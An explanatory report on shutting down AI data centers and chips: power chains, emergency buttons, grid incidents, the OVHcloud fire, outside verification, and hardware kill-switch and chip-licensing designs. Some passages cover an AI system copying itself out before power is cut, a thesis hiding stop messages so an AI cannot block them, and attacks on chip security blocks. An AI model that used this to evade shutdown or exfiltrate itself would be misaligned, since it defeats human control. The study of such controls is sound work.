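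Electricity reaches a large data center through a *substation*, where transformers lower the grid's voltage. It then passes through *switchgear*, cabinets of heavy circuit breakers that divide the supply among buildings and rooms. If the grid fails, a transfer switch here connects the generators. The next stage is the *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), which draws on batteries when the incoming voltage falters. Distribution panels carry the current to the racks. Power shelves in each rack convert it to direct current at about 50 volts, and regulators on the circuit boards lower that to the voltage the chips need, often less than one volt.

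A person can stop the current at every point on this route, but software can switch it at most of them too:

| Point | By hand | By software |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Utility staff or the site's own electricians open a breaker | The utility's control room opens it remotely |
| Switchgear | Staff trip the main breakers and can lock them open | Protective relays trip them, and motors can close some of them again |
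| Generators | Staff press the stop button or close the fuel valve | The engine controller starts and stops them |
| UPS | Staff switch off the output and open the battery breaker | Firmware chooses between grid, battery and bypass |
| Distribution panels | Staff open the breakers | Only if the breakers have remote controls |
| Rack power shelves | Staff open the breakers that feed them or unplug them | The shelf's controller turns its supplies on or off |
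| Circuit board | Staff slide the tray out of the rack | The management controller turns it off |

Opening a breaker near the grid cuts grid power to many machines, but a battery or generator between the breaker and the chips can still power them. A breaker near the chips also cuts off the battery and generator, but it covers only a few machines.

Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes a shelf with six power supplies that delivers up to 110 kW to NVIDIA's current AI rack. Its controller runs firmware that technicians can update in the field. The controller accepts network commands to turn the supplies on or off, one at a time or all together, or to power-cycle the whole rack. It can also draw power through its network cable, so it may stay on after someone cuts the shelf's mains supply.

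### The button by the door

Many computer rooms have an emergency power off (EPO) button near the exit. The button works a control circuit that opens breakers elsewhere, so the main current, which can run to thousands of amps, doesn't pass through the button. The NFPA, which publishes the US electrical code, calls this a "remote disconnect control" and defines it as a circuit that operates the disconnecting device through a relay or equivalent.

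*Define E-Stop Requirements*, a page from an HP manual, describes a simple version. A shunt trip in the room's power panel cuts the power when someone presses the emergency switch or the thermostat detects that the room is too hot. As with any shunt trip, a broken wire could disable the switch without anyone noticing, but the circuit contains no program for malware to change.

According to TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*, some owners link their buttons to a fire panel or building control system, which may cut the power automatically before the sprinklers start. If the button also has its own wires to the breakers, a person can still use it whatever the control system does. If the button is only an input to the control system, an intruder in that system could block it, much as an intruder could block a refinery's shutdown button by taking over the safety controller.

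A tripped breaker usually stays open until someone resets it by hand, but software may be able to close one that has a motor. Staff can prevent this by locking the breaker open, and they can pull many large breakers out of their housings.

### What the code requires

A fire at the Pentagon in 1959 did more than $6 million of damage, and three years later the National Fire Protection Association published its first standard for protecting computers. EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006) explains why firefighters want an emergency power-off button. If they turn off a building's main supply before using their hoses, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the equipment in the computer room live.

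Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code requires a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room or in a designated zone. It also requires a way to turn off the room's air conditioning and close its smoke dampers. Authorized staff and emergency responders must be able to reach the controls easily, according to EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC*.

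However, Article 645 is optional for most owners. It relaxes the ordinary wiring rules, for example by allowing loose power cables under a raised floor, but requires the disconnect in return. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* points out that an owner who follows the ordinary rules needs no button. It also reports that IT managers dread these buttons, which they regard as single points of failure forced on their networks. Some places are stricter. The California Code of Regulations' *Disconnecting Means* requires a similar disconnect in information technology rooms, though it allows an exception.

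US government systems have a separate rule, PE-10, in the catalog of security controls published by NIST, the federal standards agency. It calls for an emergency shutoff that authorized staff can reach and others cannot misuse. STIG Viewer's *Environmental IA Controls* (2025) reproduces the Defense Department's checklist for applying the rule. In a large server room, the switch must be near the main entrance and have a label and a protective cover. The checklist specifies the same kind of latching red button as the emergency stop on a factory machine.

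The cover is meant to prevent accidental presses. TechTarget describes these as historically a major cause of data center outages, usually because someone leaving the room mistook the button for the door release. It recommends a lift-up cover, preferably with an alarm. Since 2011 the electrical code has let an owner put a single switch in a nearby room instead of one at every exit, if the code inspector and the fire marshal agree. This should reduce accidents, but a person among the racks in an emergency has to know where the switch is.

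Removing the button altogether is probably sensible if the owner is considering only ordinary risks, because fires in computer rooms are rare and accidental presses by people looking for the door are more common. The case for removing it is weaker if the owner also wants a way to stop computers that won't respond to commands, because the button may be the only control that can stop a whole room within a second or two without using the network.

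### A battery behind the button

The EPO button may not disconnect every battery in the room. IBM's *Unit emergency power off*, part of the manual for a large server, describes a machine with an optional internal battery and its own emergency switch on the front. The owner can connect the room's emergency circuit to this switch so that the room button disconnects both the power cords and the battery.

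If the owner doesn't make that connection, the room button cuts only the mains supply. IBM warns that in some configurations the machine then "remains powered for a short time". Even the machine's own switch leaves mains power in the compartment that holds the power equipment, so that part isn't safe to touch.

Batteries inside AI racks create the same problem. They are downstream of the room's breakers, so when the breakers open, the batteries keep the computers on, as they would in any power failure. To stop the racks immediately, the emergency circuit needs a separate connection to each battery, and somebody has to test those connections.

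### Sixty data centers leave the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, counted six dips in 82 seconds in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

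Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* describes an incident in which the data centers switched themselves to backup power, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. No utility equipment had disconnected them.

How a site responds to a voltage dip depends on its UPS. A battery UPS normally powers the computers briefly, then returns them to the grid when the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS runs them from a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and someone usually has to reconnect the site to the grid by hand. Owners told NERC that many sites also count dips. Typically, three dips within a minute switch the site to backup power, where it stays until a person switches it back. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

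The computers were running on batteries and generators that their owners had bought for that purpose. A utility engineer watching only the meters would have seen much the same thing if the sites had shut down.

Similar events have followed. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and in all or part of a dozen other states, reports that about 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts dropped off, the most PJM has ever seen. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the sequence and gives preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. At 07:56, a conductor pulled free on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. The first group of data centers, drawing 2,970 megawatts, moved to backup power. This loss of demand raised the grid's voltage too high, which caused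 another 1,099 megawatts to drop off about a minute later.

If an operator cuts off only the grid feed, the batteries and generators would keep the computers on. To turn the computers off, staff also have to disable the generators and batteries.

Dominion also found that one data center fed current back into the broken line three times. A disconnected site may therefore supply power as well as use it, so anyone who opens a feed for safety should test both sides before touching anything.

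The Virginia events are also a reason not to switch off all of a region's data centers at once. In July 2026 the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limits. The grid coped, but AI sites are growing, and a sudden shutdown of several very large ones could affect other customers. Where there is time, data center operators should shut down in stages and warn the grid operator first. PJM wants data centers to stay connected through short faults, and NERC expects to include minimum requirements for this in a standard in 2027. Such a standard could still allow deliberate disconnection, which is a matter for contracts and the law.

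### Sites that make their own electricity

An ordinary data center keeps generators as a backup for outages. Some AI sites generate power all the time, because developers can install gas turbines sooner than they can get a large grid connection. Fluence's *Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory Reference Design* shows an AI site drawing on the grid, renewables and turbines. Fluence advertises its large batteries for smoothing the load, carrying the site through voltage dips and *black start*, which means starting a power plant without power from the grid.

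A utility has little control over a site like this. If it disconnects the site from the grid, the site may keep running indefinitely, or stop and then restart itself. Cutting off the turbines' fuel means closing the valve on the gas pipeline, which a different company may own. This is slower than opening a grid breaker because the turbines can burn the gas left in the pipe. Solar panels have no fuel to cut off, so someone has to disconnect them on site.

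### How long stored energy lasts

The time that a battery can run a computer follows from a simple division:

time = stored energy ÷ power

Suppose a rack draws 120 kW and has batteries sized to run it for four minutes. Four minutes is a fifteenth of an hour, so the batteries hold 120 ÷ 15 = 8 kilowatt-hours (kWh). If someone disconnects the power feed and does nothing else, the rack keeps computing for four minutes.

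The four-minute figure comes from a common design. Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1* describes the battery unit in Open Rack Version 3, a standard for data center racks. Each unit supplies 15 kW for four minutes, or 1 kWh, so the 120 kW rack needs eight of them. They are meant to give the system time to save important data and move its work to another data center.

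Current racks draw much more. NVIDIA lists its 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 as in full production, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling at 227 kW per rack. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so 227 kW should be close to the most the rack can draw. At that power, 8 kWh lasts 127 seconds, and the owner would need about 15 kWh for four minutes.

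Real batteries deliver less energy when they discharge quickly, which complicates the calculation. Delta's *Battery Backup System* gives two ratings for a battery shelf after six years of use: 24 kW for 240 seconds, or 33 kW for 90 seconds. The first is 1.6 kWh and the second is about 0.8 kWh. Ten of these shelves could run a 227 kW rack for four minutes, and seven could run it for a minute and a half.

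Power supplies also store energy in capacitors, mainly to smooth the abrupt swings in demand when thousands of GPUs start and stop work together. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the previous generation of racks stores 65 joules per GPU, or 4,680 joules for all 72. *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), a datasheet for one of those racks, lists its operating power as 132 to 140 kW, so the capacitors could run it for about a thirtieth of a second. Flex's newer supplies each store more than 1,200 joules, or more than 7,200 for a shelf of six.

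| Store | Energy | Power drawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack batteries | 8 kWh | 120 kW | 4 minutes |
| Same batteries, Vera Rubin rack | 8 kWh | 227 kW | 2 minutes 7 seconds |
| Same batteries, rack at a tenth of its power | 8 kWh | 22.7 kW | 21 minutes |
| Capacitors, GB300 rack | 4,680 J | 140 kW | 0.03 seconds |
| Capacitors, one Flex shelf | 7,200 J | 110 kW | 0.07 seconds |

The capacitor figures are upper estimates, since a power supply stops working before its capacitors are empty. Flex promises only that its supplies will hold up for more than 20 milliseconds at full load. To a person at a switch, either figure is effectively instant. Eight kWh is 4,000 times the energy in a Flex shelf's capacitors, so if a rack has batteries, how long it runs depends on them. An owner who relies on a central UPS may not put batteries in the rack.

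In two minutes, a 100-gigabit network connection can carry about 1.6 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If staff are shutting down the data center because an AI system might copy itself elsewhere, they should disconnect the network before the power or at the same time. Software can also extend the time by slowing the chips, as the third row of the table shows.

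Fuel lasts much longer than any of these. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kWh of electricity per liter, so two liters can supply as much energy as all the batteries in the 120 kW rack. A 10,000-liter tank could run one Vera Rubin rack for about a week, not counting its cooling.

NVIDIA's next power design distributes direct current at 800 volts and supports racks that draw more than a megawatt. Such a rack would use up 8 kWh in under 30 seconds. But NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes combining capacitors with long-duration batteries, which could run the site for longer than today's rack batteries do. High-voltage direct current is also harder to interrupt. When a breaker's contacts open, an arc can keep carrying current between them. Alternating current falls to zero many times a second, which helps put out the arc, but direct current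 sustains it unless the breaker is designed to extinguish it.

### Why every feed has to open

Owners who can't tolerate an outage usually install two complete power supply chains, A and B, each able to carry the whole load. If each is out 1% of the time and they fail independently, both will be out at once only 0.01% of the time.

The same arrangement makes the machines harder to shut down. If each breaker opens on command 99% of the time and failures are independent, two breakers on parallel feeds would both open about 98% of the time. With eight feeds, all the breakers would open about 92% of the time. Two breakers in series, as at Salem, would cut the power 99.99% of the time, because only one of them has to open.

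The GB300 rack in the datasheet has "4+4" power shelves, which normally means that four can carry the load and the other four are spare. Turning off half of them may not affect the computers. Even with only one or two left, the rack might keep running at reduced power.

An engineer could get around this by putting a switch where the feeds have already joined, which in an NVIDIA rack is the busbar. The switch would also cut off any battery shelves that feed the busbar through it. But at 227 kW and 52 volts, it would have to interrupt more than 4,000 amps, and every rack would need one. Each switch would also be a single part whose failure stops the whole rack, which is what the duplicate feeds were meant to avoid.

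### The fire in Strasbourg

Early on 10 March 2021, a fire destroyed one building and damaged another at a data center in Strasbourg owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud. Nobody was hurt, but about 3.6 million websites went offline. The investigation report by France's industrial accident bureau (BEA-RI), *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), gives an unusually full account of people trying to turn off a data center in an emergency.

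The site had two redundant 20-kilovolt feeds, diesel generators and rooms full of lead batteries. At 00:35 a UPS unit and its batteries caught fire almost simultaneously, in two separate rooms. Firefighters arrived at 00:59 and found electric arcs in the power room. The fire service's own report describes arcs of more than a meter around the door, according to TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*. They could not safely use large amounts of water until the power was off, and that took a long time:

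1. At 01:13 OVH's staff shut off the backup power in the burning building. At 01:28 they did the same in the site's other three working buildings.
2. The utility's on-call team arrived at 01:27. The utility had already declined to switch off the substation that fed the burning building, because the substation belonged to OVH, and by now the fire made it too dangerous to approach.
3. At 01:50 the utility cut the supply remotely, from a substation further up the line.
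4. At 02:14 there was still current in the building, which was by then burning from top to bottom.

BEA-RI found no site-wide cut-off that people could easily reach during a fire. The generators would have started automatically when grid power went off, even during a fire, so OVH's staff had to disable them first. Nobody knew precisely how long the batteries would last, but the investigators estimated about 20 minutes after the other power sources had stopped.

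Accounts differ by about an hour on when the power was finally off, which mattered greatly to firefighters using hoses near equipment that might still have been live. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe from about 02:30. A summary of the fire service's report, posted to the NANOG mailing list for network engineers, says the supply was disconnected at 03:28 and that current was still present in the inverters, the parts of a UPS that turn battery power into alternating current.

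The slow power cut was only one reason for the loss. The building had no sprinklers, air could flow freely between its floors, and the only hydrant supplied too little water. Still, BEA-RI concluded that an operator should be able to isolate a data center without waiting for an outside company, and that this means stopping the grid supply, disabling the generators and discharging the batteries. OVH told the investigators that it had since invited fire services to visit all its sites.

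### When the network locks the doors

The staff at Strasbourg were on site but had no switch, whereas Facebook's engineers couldn't get to their working data centers on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command accidentally disconnected the network that links the company's data centers, and a bug prevented a tool from blocking the command. Facebook (2021) explained that its normal network and its separate emergency (out-of-band) network were then both unavailable, along with many of its internal tools.

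Facebook sent engineers to the data centers. Strong physical security slowed their entry, and the equipment inside is designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees were locked out of their offices when their digital badges stopped working. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not enter the data centers. Facebook's account describes delays rather than a complete lockout, and the outage ended that evening.

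Facebook's engineers were trying to restore a service, but staff trying to shut down a site by hand would have had the same trouble getting through the doors. With the networks down, they could not have sent power commands to the servers' management controllers either. Staff can rely on a manual breaker during a network outage only if they can reach it without the network. The badge readers and locks must work offline, and staff must still be able to find the phone numbers of the people who know where the breaker is.

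Facebook argued that better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That seems right for a social network. To allow an emergency shutdown, a company could keep strict security on its servers but put the power controls in a separate room that opens with a mechanical key. The company would have to guard the key as carefully as the servers, because anyone holding it could shut down the site.

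Facebook's engineers also raised the load gradually when they turned things back on, as they had practiced in drills. Some data centers had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and reversing these suddenly could have endangered the electrical systems.

### Checking from outside

If a company tells a government it has turned off a data center, the electricity meter alone can't confirm it, because the Virginia events show that a site can draw almost nothing from the grid while its computers are running. An outsider would need readings from every power source, including the generators, any solar panels and the gas supply. Exhaust fumes, engine noise and fuel deliveries would also reveal that a site was running on generators.

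Low power consumption is weaker evidence that the machines are off than zero consumption. Facebook's power use fell by tens of megawatts when its network failed, although the machines were still on. If a 100-megawatt site cuts its consumption by 99%, the remaining megawatt could be going to lighting, pumps and standby power, or to four Vera Rubin racks at full power.

Power readings can also mislead in the other direction. NVIDIA's GB300 racks have a "power burner" mode, which keeps the GPUs drawing power after their work has stopped and then reduces it gradually to avoid a sudden drop in demand on the grid. The owner can adjust the settings in software. A steady reading therefore shows that a rack is on, but not that it is doing useful work.

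Heat is harder to hide than a meter reading, because a site that uses 100 megawatts has to get rid of almost 100 megawatts of heat. An infrared camera on an aircraft or satellite should be able to detect whether large cooling equipment is warm. But water in the cooling system stays warm for some time after a shutdown, and a few racks still running in a big building may not warm the outside enough to notice.

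Inspection is the most reliable way to confirm that a data center is off, if the owner allows it. Inspectors can follow OSHA's lockout procedure, which ends with a test that the power is off. They would have to do this for the grid feeds, the generators, the UPS and any batteries in the racks. To check that the site stays off after they leave, they could put tamper-evident seals on the locks and install cameras.

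Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the harder problem of how countries could check what each other's data centers are doing. They think it would be difficult to tell what a chip is doing from its power consumption if a government is trying to hide the work. They also think physical inspections could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing security cameras, though the owner's government would have to let them in.

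Inspectors also need to know where the data centers are. Scher and Thiergart warn that secret ones may be hard to detect and that developers can spread one training run over many sites, so turning off one building might not stop the run. They recommend tracking the chips, starting at the factories that make them.

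## Off switches built into AI chips

A government that wants to cut the power to a data center has to find it first, and then either get inside or persuade the owner to help. A *chip license*, a signed, expiring permission that a chip must hold to compute, avoids both problems. When the license expires, the chip stops until someone supplies a new license, so the issuer can stop the chip by not renewing it.

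Licenses could also stop an AI system that runs in many buildings at once, which has "no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026). If the issuer stopped renewing licenses, every chip that needed one would eventually stop, wherever it was. So far, the idea exists mainly as designs.

### The first proposals

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for data center chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a security module on each chip that checks for a license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS compares this to the keys that unlock paid software. The licenses were first meant to enforce US export controls, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its license expired. Co-author Tim Fist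 also suggested letting developers deploy a model only if it had scored well enough on a safety test, according to *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024).

CNAS found that leading chips already had many of the necessary features, but that manufacturers had not designed them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make these features secure enough.

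Other researchers proposed variations. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) suggests requiring a license only for computations above a certain size, which could exempt small jobs. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a license covers a fixed amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or slows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a national regulator or treaty body issue the licenses, so that it could pause AI development after the chips were in use.

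### A license that firmware checks

James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a simple version that could run on chips already sold. The license is a small file containing a chip's identification number, a serial number and the number of clock cycles allowed, which are the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, enough for just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

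The firmware handles each license as follows:

1. When the chip starts or uses up a license, the firmware looks for another one with the right chip number, a valid signature and a higher serial number than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another license.

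Petrie thought manufacturers could deploy this kind of licensing within a year, because NVIDIA's H100 chip apparently already had the main security features it needs. NVIDIA had done something more complicated in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards. But that March the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. Petrie warned of a similar weakness in licensing. If the manufacturer signs a flawed firmware version, owners who have not updated past it can keep exploiting the flaw indefinitely.

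The firmware also needs somewhere safe to record which licenses it has used. The chip's fuses are suitable because nobody can reset a blown fuse, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If 100 fuses had to last five years at one per license, the chip could accept a new license only every 18 days. A regulator that refused to renew a license might have to wait that long for the chip to stop, or longer if the owner had saved up licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more.

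### Thousands of checks in one chip

An attacker who defeats the firmware's check has unlocked the chip. In September 2025, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building the check into the chip's circuits and repeating it thousands of times. Each small circuit, or "security block", performs a simple operation that the chip can't do without. It might send data left or right, for example, depending on the first digit of the address. Each block works independently:

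1. The block generates a *nonce*, a random number 128 bits long that it will use only once.
2. Other circuits collect the nonces and send them to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authorizer wants the chip to keep running, it signs a license that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
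5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The nonce prevents the owner from using a license twice. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and each block takes two licenses a day for five years. They would use about 36 trillion nonces, but there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible ones, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

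Petrie calls the block a "deadman's switch", and it works like a fail-safe trip. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Shielding a licensed chip doesn't help its owner, because the shield also keeps out the next license.

The blocks take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

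### Breaking the blocks

Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a billion-dollar budget from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Stopping a government is a harder aim. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas breaking into a computer usually requires finding only one way in. The attacker could use a focused ion beam to rewire the chip, but most such tools are too coarse for the newest chips, and each chip would need thousands of precise edits. Briefly disturbing a block's voltage or firing a laser at it might make it skip its check, but these methods are unreliable even against one circuit, and they would have to work on thousands.

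But if the blocks are identical, one design mistake affects all of them, as with the two breakers at Salem. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs in each chip. Some blocks would use a counter instead of random numbers, and others would use different kinds of encryption, including some that should resist quantum computers.

One of the designs uses no encryption. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain the 50 that the block requests. Someone who had read 100 licenses would know at most half the secret. They would typically need to guess 25 of the next 50 bits, which leaves 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, combinations. Petrie makes the block wait a second between attempts, so trying them all would take about a year. An attacker who could keep restarting the block until it requested mostly known bits would need less time.

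### Lead time, outgoing data and false stops

New chips take years to design and manufacture, and older chips stay in use long after that. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks from a certain date, chips without them would still provide half the computing power 10 months after that date and an eighth after 30 months. An authorizer could not stop those older chips by withholding licenses unless they had the firmware version of the security blocks.

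The nonces also have to be sent out of the data center. Petrie estimates this at about 10 kB of data and notes that it may worry owners who keep a data center off outside networks to protect its secrets. A nonce is 16 bytes, so 10 kB is enough for roughly 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kB. Guards could not easily check this data for stolen information, because random numbers look much like encrypted text. A password or a short piece of code would fit easily, but stealing a large model this way would be slow. If 100,000 chips each sent 10 kB twice a day, the total would be 2 GB a day, so a one-terabyte model would take about 500 days.

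Thousands of blocks make a chip harder to unlock but give it more ways to fail. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a given year, and one broken block ruins the chip. A chip with 10,000 blocks would then have about a 1% chance of failing that year, so a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects manufacturers to control this risk as they do for the many other circuits they add to chips.

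### The Princeton design

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, describes a GPU that keeps running until it receives a message to stop. A trusted monitor outside the GPU sends this message, which is 64 bytes long and encrypted. A small module on the GPU inspects data on its way to memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the AI model. The module checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject copies of old messages. If the message is genuine, the module disables the GPU's computing or slows it down. Software cannot give the module any other instructions.

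Forzani wrote the circuit in a hardware description language, which engineers use to specify a chip before manufacturing it, and tested it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched correctly between its two states. It checked a message in about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a microsecond at 1.7 billion cycles a second. It took up less than a millionth of the chip's area, about as much as one or two of Petrie's blocks. Neither GPU is a commercial AI chip, and Forzani tested only the circuit's design, so an attack on a physical chip might reveal other weaknesses.

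Forzani also tried disguising the stop message as ordinary sentences, presumably so that an AI system would not recognize and block it. The GPU could decode the sentences only by running a language model on them. The disguise was imperfect because software could detect that the sentences were statistically unusual, and decoding them produced a distinctive pattern of activity on the GPU.

The Princeton design could stop a chip almost at once, while a license may take days to expire. But like energize-to-trip wiring, the Princeton design needs a signal to shut the chip down, so the chip keeps running if someone disables the monitor or blocks its message. The design also stores a secret that an attacker with the right equipment might extract, whereas Petrie's main design stores only a public key, which can't be used to forge licenses. A manufacturer could put both mechanisms in one chip, using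 the message for emergencies and the license in case the message never arrives.

### China's questions and NVIDIA's objection

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over concerns that the H20, an AI chip it sold in China, could be tracked and turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and said US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

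The following week NVIDIA published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In it, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security has many layers so that no single weakness can shut down a system, he argued, and a kill switch deliberately adds such a weakness. He pointed out that hospitals, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems all use NVIDIA's GPUs. He compared a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Features like remotely wiping a lost phone are different, he wrote, because they are optional software that the owner controls.

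Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. It protected people's communications but gave the government a backdoor to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argued that the mere existence of the backdoor made people trust the system less.

Chip-license designers have answers to some of these objections. CNAS argues that licensing needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors, and buyers would know in advance that a chip needed a license. With Petrie's blocks, the owner can relay messages to and from the authorizer, so the authorizer needs no connection into the data center. Unlike the Clipper Chip, a license doesn't let anyone read the owner's data.

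Reber's objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. The thousands of blocks protect against someone trying to unlock a chip, but they all depend on the authorizer's private keys. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of those keys, the chips would stop working permanently. Keeping backups in several places would guard against this, but each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

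Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties to make stolen keys less useful. The example in the firmware paper is two-thirds of approved regulators. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys to forge a license, but any four regulators could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

The parking brake is a fair comparison, even if the buyer knows about the remote control. Supporters of licensing have to argue that some AI chips are dangerous enough to justify it. CNAS would apply licenses mainly to data center chips, which would exempt the GPU in a hospital scanner but not the chips in a data center the hospital relies on.

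### Chip-security bills in Congress

The main chip-security bill in Congress would check where chips are without turning them off. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among those behind the House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. One way to check is to measure a signal's travel time, which locates the chip to within about 50 miles, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

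The CAIS Action Fund supports the bill and says it forbids kill switches. But the wording it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That would not prevent a manufacturer from building one voluntarily.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department a year to start requiring a security mechanism for exported chips. That mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections don't have to be unannounced, so owners could move chips before inspectors arrived.

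The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

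In July 2026, senators planned to add the bill, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. All three aim to limit China's access to AI chips or the equipment for making them. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

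On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and expected to release the text within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress still has to pass the package.

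The US government could use a location check to learn that someone had smuggled a chip, but the chip would keep working. If the chip needed a license to run, the issuer could stop it by refusing the next renewal.

### Who can stop a licensed chip

With licensing, people in the building could also stop the chips by disconnecting the cable that brings the licenses, but this would be slow. Petrie suggests that licenses last for days, so that a network fault doesn't immediately stop a data center. The blocks also count operations rather than hours, so a chip that works slowly can run longer on one license. Staff who needed to stop the chips quickly would still have to cut the power.

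Licenses are much better at keeping chips off. Each of Petrie's blocks has an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. If someone closes a breaker and the servers restart automatically, the chips still can't compute until the authorizer signs new licenses. The firmware version is weaker because a stored license would be enough to start the chip again.

The authorizer would have trouble confirming that the chips had stopped. It knows which licenses it has refused, but not whether someone has found a way around the blocks. Petrie suggests that future blocks could keep a signed record of the work they allow. Without one, the authorizer would need power readings or an inspection, and it might not know where the chips are.

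Whoever holds the signing keys gains the most control. They can stop chips in another country, and the people who own or run those chips can't overrule the decision. A thief with the same keys could turn the chips back on. In Petrie's design, the public key is part of each block's wiring, so the manufacturer can't replace the key or fix a mistake in the blocks after it has sold the chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

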